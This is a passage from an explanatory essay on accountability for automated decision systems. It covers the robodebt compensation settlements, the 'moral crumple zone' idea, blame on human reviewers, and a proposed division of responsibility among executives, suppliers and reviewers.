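Refunds did not compensate anyone for the distress or the effects of losing the money. The government settled a class action in November 2020 and paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants appealed that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. The Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth another A$475 million, on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer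 the payments.

SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that about 125,000 people will share the new compensation. That is A$3,800 each on average. Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive it, and about a third as many people registered as got refunds. Some of those who didn't register may not have been eligible, but a registration requirement also excludes people who missed the notice or were tired of dealing with government letters. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027. Individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging alone.

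### Who answers for the errors

After a failure, blame often falls on the last person who handled the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

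Claims reviewers are easy to blame for missed errors. A reviewer who reads 120 cases a day, 0.5% of which contain errors, and catches 80% of those errors will still miss about 30 a year. A manager who later opens one of those files will see the reviewer's name under a mistake that now looks obvious. Seeded cases, which contain deliberately planted errors, provide a fairer standard. If most reviewers miss a similar error under the same conditions, the conditions are at fault, and the person who set the caseload should answer for it.

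Organisations can also blame the software. In autumn 2026, Meta restricted accounts belonging to the Brazilian president's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a US Senate candidate, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). That may be true, but somebody chose those systems and decided how much they could do without approval.

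Under a sensible arrangement, people answer for what they control, and their responsibilities are written down before launch. A named executive answers for the decision to use the system, the number of decisions it makes, its staffing and any delay in stopping it. The supplier answers for defects in the model and for changing it without notice. Reviewers answer for careless work only if they had enough time, the relevant facts and real authority to overrule the system. Anyone who hides a warning answers separately for hiding it.

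Holding senior people responsible is difficult even after a thorough inquiry. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared four of corrupt conduct and found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was the official who misled the Ombudsman, and the other was a Human Services manager who had misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The anti-corruption commission referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation aren't admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.
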